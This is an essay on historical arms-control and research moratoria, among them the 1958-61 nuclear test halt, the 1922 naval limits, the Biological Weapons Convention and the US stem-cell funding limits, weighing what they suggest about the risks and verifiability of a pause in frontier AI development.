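The United States and the Soviet Union both stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958. The Soviet Union ended the halt in September 1961 and set off dozens of explosions in about two months. Opponents of an AI pause can point to this case, to Japan's withdrawal from the naval limits of 1922, and to the secret Soviet biological weapons programme. American limits on funding for embryonic stem-cell research, which began in 2001, are closer to a pause by one country, because no treaty bound other countries.

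A rival that cheats does not necessarily gain a lasting lead. Even if it does, the country that held back may be better off than if both had raced.

### The nuclear test moratorium, 1958 to 1961

The United States was ahead when the nuclear testing halt began. In 1958 it carried out 77 tests and the Soviet Union 34, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*. That August, President Eisenhower announced that the United States would stop testing for a year from 31 October if the other nuclear powers also stopped, while they negotiated a permanent ban. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes how the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all fitted in last-minute tests before the talks. The halt had no binding treaty or inspectors.

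The halt applied to test explosions but not to weapons production. The American stockpile grew from 7,345 warheads in 1958 to 22,229 in 1961, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE Fact Stockpile 1993*.

Some safety work continued too. Scientists at the Los Alamos laboratory ran experiments that released almost no nuclear energy, to find out whether an accident could set off a warhead. They found problems in several weapons, but some of the design changes had to wait until testing resumed, according to *Hydronuclear experiments*, a summary of the work. An AI pause could cause the same kind of delay if researchers needed a large training run to confirm that a safety method worked.

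In July 1961 a panel under the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky advised President Kennedy on whether to resume testing. The *Report of the Ad Hoc Panel on Nuclear Testing*, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, compares three futures:

- If neither country tested, the United States would keep some superiority for a while.
- If only the Soviet Union tested, in secret and extensively, it could take the lead in as little as three to four years.
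- If both resumed, they would probably reach about the same level fairly soon.

By this reasoning, the leader had more to lose from open competition than from a halt that both sides observed. The panel did not know whether the Soviet Union was observing the halt. Soviet scientists could have tested underground undetected, although the Arms Control Association counts no Soviet tests in 1959 or 1960. The panel also thought no American test was urgent enough for a reasonable delay to be critical.

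Meanwhile, the Soviet Union was preparing to resume nuclear testing. American intelligence officers concluded in *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 11–11–61* (1961) that Soviet leaders had probably made the decision in late July, after many months of preparation at the test sites. The officers thought the Soviet military wanted to develop missile defences and the government wanted to look tough in the dispute over Berlin. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, the Soviet negotiator Semyon Tsarapkin gave as another reason that the United States was ahead and his country could not let it keep that advantage. Under a mutual AI pause, China would likewise have to accept staying behind the United States.

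Moscow announced the resumption on 30 August, so no one had to detect a secret violation. American officials learned of the announcement beforehand through intelligence channels, according to a State Department *Editorial Note*, and the White House replied about two hours after the broadcast. The first Soviet test came on 1 September. The foreword to Ogle's *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (1985), an official history, counts 45 Soviet explosions in 65 days. The Arms Control Association gives 59 for the year, so American monitors probably missed some of the smaller ones.

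### A slow and difficult restart

The United States had dismantled most of what it needed for testing. It resumed underground testing in mid-September but did not test in the atmosphere until 25 April 1962, almost eight months after the first Soviet explosion.

In *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament*, an address the White House released in March 1962, Kennedy said that a free society could not keep its best scientists preparing for an experiment that might never take place, or hold large laboratories on standby in case another country broke an agreement. His government had studied the idea and found it impossible. An AI company that kept serving customers during a pause could more easily stay ready to resume development, because its engineers and data centres would stay busy.

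Ogle describes three failures in the American high-altitude tests in the Pacific. In early June 1962 the crew lost reliable tracking of a missile and destroyed its warhead in flight. Later that month another missile exploded 59 seconds after launch, and debris fell on the island where the crew worked. In July a third burned on its launch pad and contaminated it with plutonium. Kennedy was pressing for the tests to finish quickly. The failures had technical causes and might have happened without a moratorium, but they show how much can go wrong when a government restarts dangerous work under pressure.

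The restart also made up for much of the testing that the halt had postponed. The two countries carried out no tests in 1959 or 1960, then 244 in 1961 and 1962. That averages 61 a year over the four years, compared with 48 in 1957, before the rush to beat the moratorium.

### Who gained from the resumption?

Kennedy said that the 1961 tests did not by themselves give the Soviet Union nuclear superiority, but that another series might if the West made no further progress. He was justifying a return to atmospheric testing, so he had no reason to understate the Soviet gains. A panel under the physicist Hans Bethe reached a similar view in its *Report of Foreign Weapons Evaluation Group* that January. The panel called several Soviet devices impressive but thought the Soviet Union would need more tests to match American technology in light weapons.

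According to an unofficial copy of the CIA's *DCI Briefing to Joint Chiefs of Staff* (1963), the Soviet Union was ahead in very powerful weapons by July 1963, after heavy testing by both sides. The two countries were roughly level in the middle range, and the United States led in lighter weapons and most battlefield weapons. The Soviet Union had therefore gained a lead in one category but not overall.

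The damage to trust lasted longer. Kennedy said the United States now knew enough "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium". In the talks that followed, American negotiators asked for as many as 20 inspections a year, then eight to ten, and Kennedy was willing to consider five or six. The Soviet Union offered two or three at most, and at times none. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors would have "discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". Burr and Montford report that new American data had exaggerated how hard it was to tell an underground test from an earthquake, and this mistake made agreement harder.

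In August 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain settled for a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. They could detect most of these tests without entering each other's territory. Underground testing continued, and the United States carried out 45 tests in 1964, more than in 1957. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did not stop the competition to build better weapons.

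### The naval limits of 1922

The Washington Naval Treaty, signed on 6 February 1922 (Naval History and Heritage Command, *Washington Naval Treaty*), stopped most battleship construction and required the main naval powers to scrap many battleships they already had. It set the tonnage of the United States, Britain and Japan at a ratio of 5:5:3. That came to 18 large warships for the United States, 20 for Britain and 10 for Japan, according to StrategyPage's *An Overlooked Angle on the Naval Arms Limitation Treaties*.

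Japan accepted third place partly because the agreement also restricted its rivals. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains that Katō Tomosaburō, the head of Japan's delegation, saw that a mutual limit would shrink the American fleet too. The United States and Britain also agreed to limit their Pacific bases, which made it harder for them to fight near Japan. *Naval Arms Control 1921* judges that the bargain eventually turned out well for Japan, though few people saw this at first.

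The treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, destroyers and submarines, so the navies competed in those instead. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, extended the limits (Ramold, 2022, *London Naval Treaty*). Japan built some cruisers above the permitted weight, but it ended its participation openly. It gave formal notice on 29 December 1934, three years after occupying Manchuria and after long complaints about its lower ratio (EBSCO, *Japan Renounces Disarmament Treaties*).

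The Washington Naval Treaty required two years' notice to withdraw, so its limits stayed in force until the end of 1936. Japan laid down the *Yamato*, the first of the two largest battleships ever built, in November 1937. Other navies therefore had a long time to respond before construction began, and a battleship then took years to finish.

The gap did narrow, but the treaty was only partly responsible. For much of the 1920s and early 1930s, Congress did not pay for all the ships the United States was allowed to build, while Japan built close to its own limits. In December 1941 Japan had more aircraft carriers than the United States, though fewer battleships. Japan could not keep its lead in carriers because the treaties had limited ships but not American shipyards, steelworks and factories. Within about two years of entering the war, the United States had far more carriers.

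Without the Washington Naval Treaty, the United States could have built a larger fleet in the 1920s, and stronger bases in Guam and the Philippines might have mattered in 1941. But Japan would have built more too, and Congress had shown little interest in paying for a naval arms race. The restriction on bases probably did more harm than the limit on battleships, since nobody could build a fortified harbour quickly once war was close.

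### The Biological Weapons Convention

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969, before any treaty required it. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, banned its members from developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons but allowed research for defence and medicine. The convention had no inspectors. The Soviet Union was one of its three depositary governments, which keep the treaty's official records.

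The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme at about the time it joined the Biological Weapons Convention. It hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation for making medicines. The wider programme came to employ tens of thousands of people, who worked on weapons using anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases. Former Soviet officials have said they assumed the American renunciation of such weapons was a trick. A country can therefore cheat because it wrongly believes its rival is cheating, and a pause without inspections gives it no way to check.

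The first strong clue to the Soviet programme came in April 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. American officials suspected a violation, but outsiders did not learn the scale of the programme until Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992, 17 years after the convention took effect.

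This is the clearest of the four cases of cheating, and it gave the Soviet Union a long lead in the banned weapons. The United States had stopped competing, so almost any secret programme would have put the Soviet Union ahead. But there is little evidence that the lead gave the Soviet Union power over the United States, whose nuclear weapons could still deter an attack. Nixon's advisers had thought biological weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal and might give weaker countries a cheap way to threaten America. An American programme would have increased the risk of an accident like the one at Sverdlovsk without ending the Soviet programme.

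A country that paused AI would have the same protection only if its other weapons could deter a rival with better AI. The Soviet example would be little reassurance if advanced AI could disable those weapons.

The discovery led to a 1992 agreement that Russia, Britain and the United States would visit one another's sites, but the visits broke down within a few years over access to Russian military laboratories. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the whole biological weapons convention, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets. Kennedy, by contrast, had responded to broken trust by demanding more inspection.

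### The limits on stem-cell funding

On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal money for research on human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into almost any kind of cell in the body. Scientists could use that money only for cell lines that already existed. The United States was a leader in the field, and researchers at the University of Wisconsin had first isolated the cells in 1998. Other countries, including Britain and South Korea, could carry on as before.

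Under the rule, companies, charities and states could still pay for research on new cell lines, and in 2004 California voters approved $3 billion in bonds for stem-cell research. A laboratory with both federal and other funding had to keep the two separate, sometimes by buying the same equipment twice. President Obama lifted the limit in March 2009.

The economists Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern estimated in 2012 that American output in the field had fallen 35 to 40 per cent below what it would otherwise have been. The shortfall was concentrated in 2001 to 2003 and then shrank, partly because scientists at leading American universities worked with colleagues abroad. Those scientists could share in progress made elsewhere, which would be much harder for American AI companies if China kept its best work secret.

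South Korea seemed to have moved ahead in 2004 and 2005, when the scientist Hwang Woo-suk claimed to have made stem cells from cloned human embryos. But investigators found that he had fabricated the results, so anyone who changed policy because of them would have been responding to a lead that did not exist.

A more important advance came from Japan, where Shinya Yamanaka's group turned ordinary mouse cells into cells much like embryonic stem cells in 2006. In 2007 his group and one in Wisconsin each did the same with human cells. The new method needed no embryos, so a lead in the restricted research mattered less than it had in 2001. An AI pause that limited only today's methods could similarly let a rival catch up by finding a different one.

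### Did restraint leave the leader worse off?

| Case | Did a rival cheat? | Did a rival gain a lasting lead? | Was the leader worse off than if it had raced? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests | It prepared in secret, then resumed openly | Only in very powerful weapons | Probably not, since racing would also have closed the gap |
| Naval limits | In a minor way, on the weight of cruisers | No | Uncertain, though the limits on bases had a cost |
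| Biological weapons | Yes, on a huge scale | Yes, in the banned weapons | Little sign of it |
| Stem-cell funding | There was no agreement to break | No clear one | In research output, for several years |

The last column depends on a guess about what would have happened otherwise. Only the Panofsky panel made that comparison at the time, and it did not consider political effects or the danger of war. The stem-cell estimate is the best measured, but it concerns scientific papers, not national security.

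None of the cases clearly shows a rival using a pause to gain a lasting overall advantage. The cases do show that a leader can lose its readiness to restart and that a follower may refuse to stay second. Either could make an AI pause backfire.

### How AI differs

Knowledge about AI spreads much faster than knowledge about nuclear weapons did. The Soviet Union tested its first two-stage hydrogen bomb in November 1955, three years after the United States, while DeepSeek matched OpenAI's first reasoning model in four months. By 1961, the Soviet Union had to do most of its own weapons research, so its behaviour is weak evidence of how far a follower that depends on copying could advance alone.

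The resources for resuming work would also grow more during an AI pause than they did during the nuclear moratorium. The American nuclear stockpile tripled during the moratorium, but a larger stockpile did not in itself lead to better warheads. Compute directly speeds up AI research, and at the rate in Gan's model it would grow 64-fold during a three-year pause.

The leader in AI would also have less time to respond. The intelligence officers who studied the Soviet resumption of testing thought no newly developed weapon could affect Soviet military strength within the next few months. Kennedy expected Soviet laboratories to spend two or three years analyzing their data. An AI model can be ready to use soon after training, especially for hacking, so an eight-month delay like the one in 1961 could be far more harmful.

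Some parts of AI development are harder to monitor than a nuclear programme, but others are not. *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, an opinion article from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, argues that nuclear programmes need rare materials and visible facilities, while the ingredients of AI are spread across the world economy. This is true of ideas and skilled people, but the largest data centres are at least as visible as a nuclear test site. The 1963 treaty left out underground tests because they were hard to monitor. A similar AI agreement would limit large training runs but not research on algorithms. It might prevent some of the most dangerous projects, but progress would continue in areas that inspectors couldn't monitor.

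Biological weapons are a better comparison for the later years of a long pause. People can make them secretly in ordinary laboratories, with equipment that also has peaceful uses. If better algorithms eventually let people train dangerous AI on a modest number of chips, inspectors would face much the same problem.

The article favours rules that a country has reason to follow whatever its rival does, such as keeping humans in control of lethal force. Nixon's decision on biological weapons fits this description. The United States did not restart its programme when it learned about the Soviet one, because it still saw little use for the weapons. A pause on AI would be equally stable only if the leading country thought that continuing would endanger itself, even with a rival close behind.

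A mutual pause on frontier AI would mainly need two countries to sign, fewer than the five the naval treaty needed. But other countries can catch up while the main rivals pause. France tested its first nuclear weapon in February 1960, in the middle of the testing moratorium, and China followed in October 1964.

Four cases can show how restraint succeeds or fails, but not how often. These four are well known partly because something went wrong in them, and agreements that hold attract less attention. Nuclear testing has also had a much longer halt than the one that began in 1958. The Soviet Union last tested in October 1990 and the United States in September 1992, and neither Russia nor the United States had carried out another nuclear test explosion by October 2025, according to the Arms Control Association, although the treaty banning all tests has never entered into force. By then the Cold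 War was over, and scientists could study warheads with much better computer simulations. Looking only at the 1958 halt would suggest that a pause in testing lasts less than three years, even though the later one has lasted more than 30.
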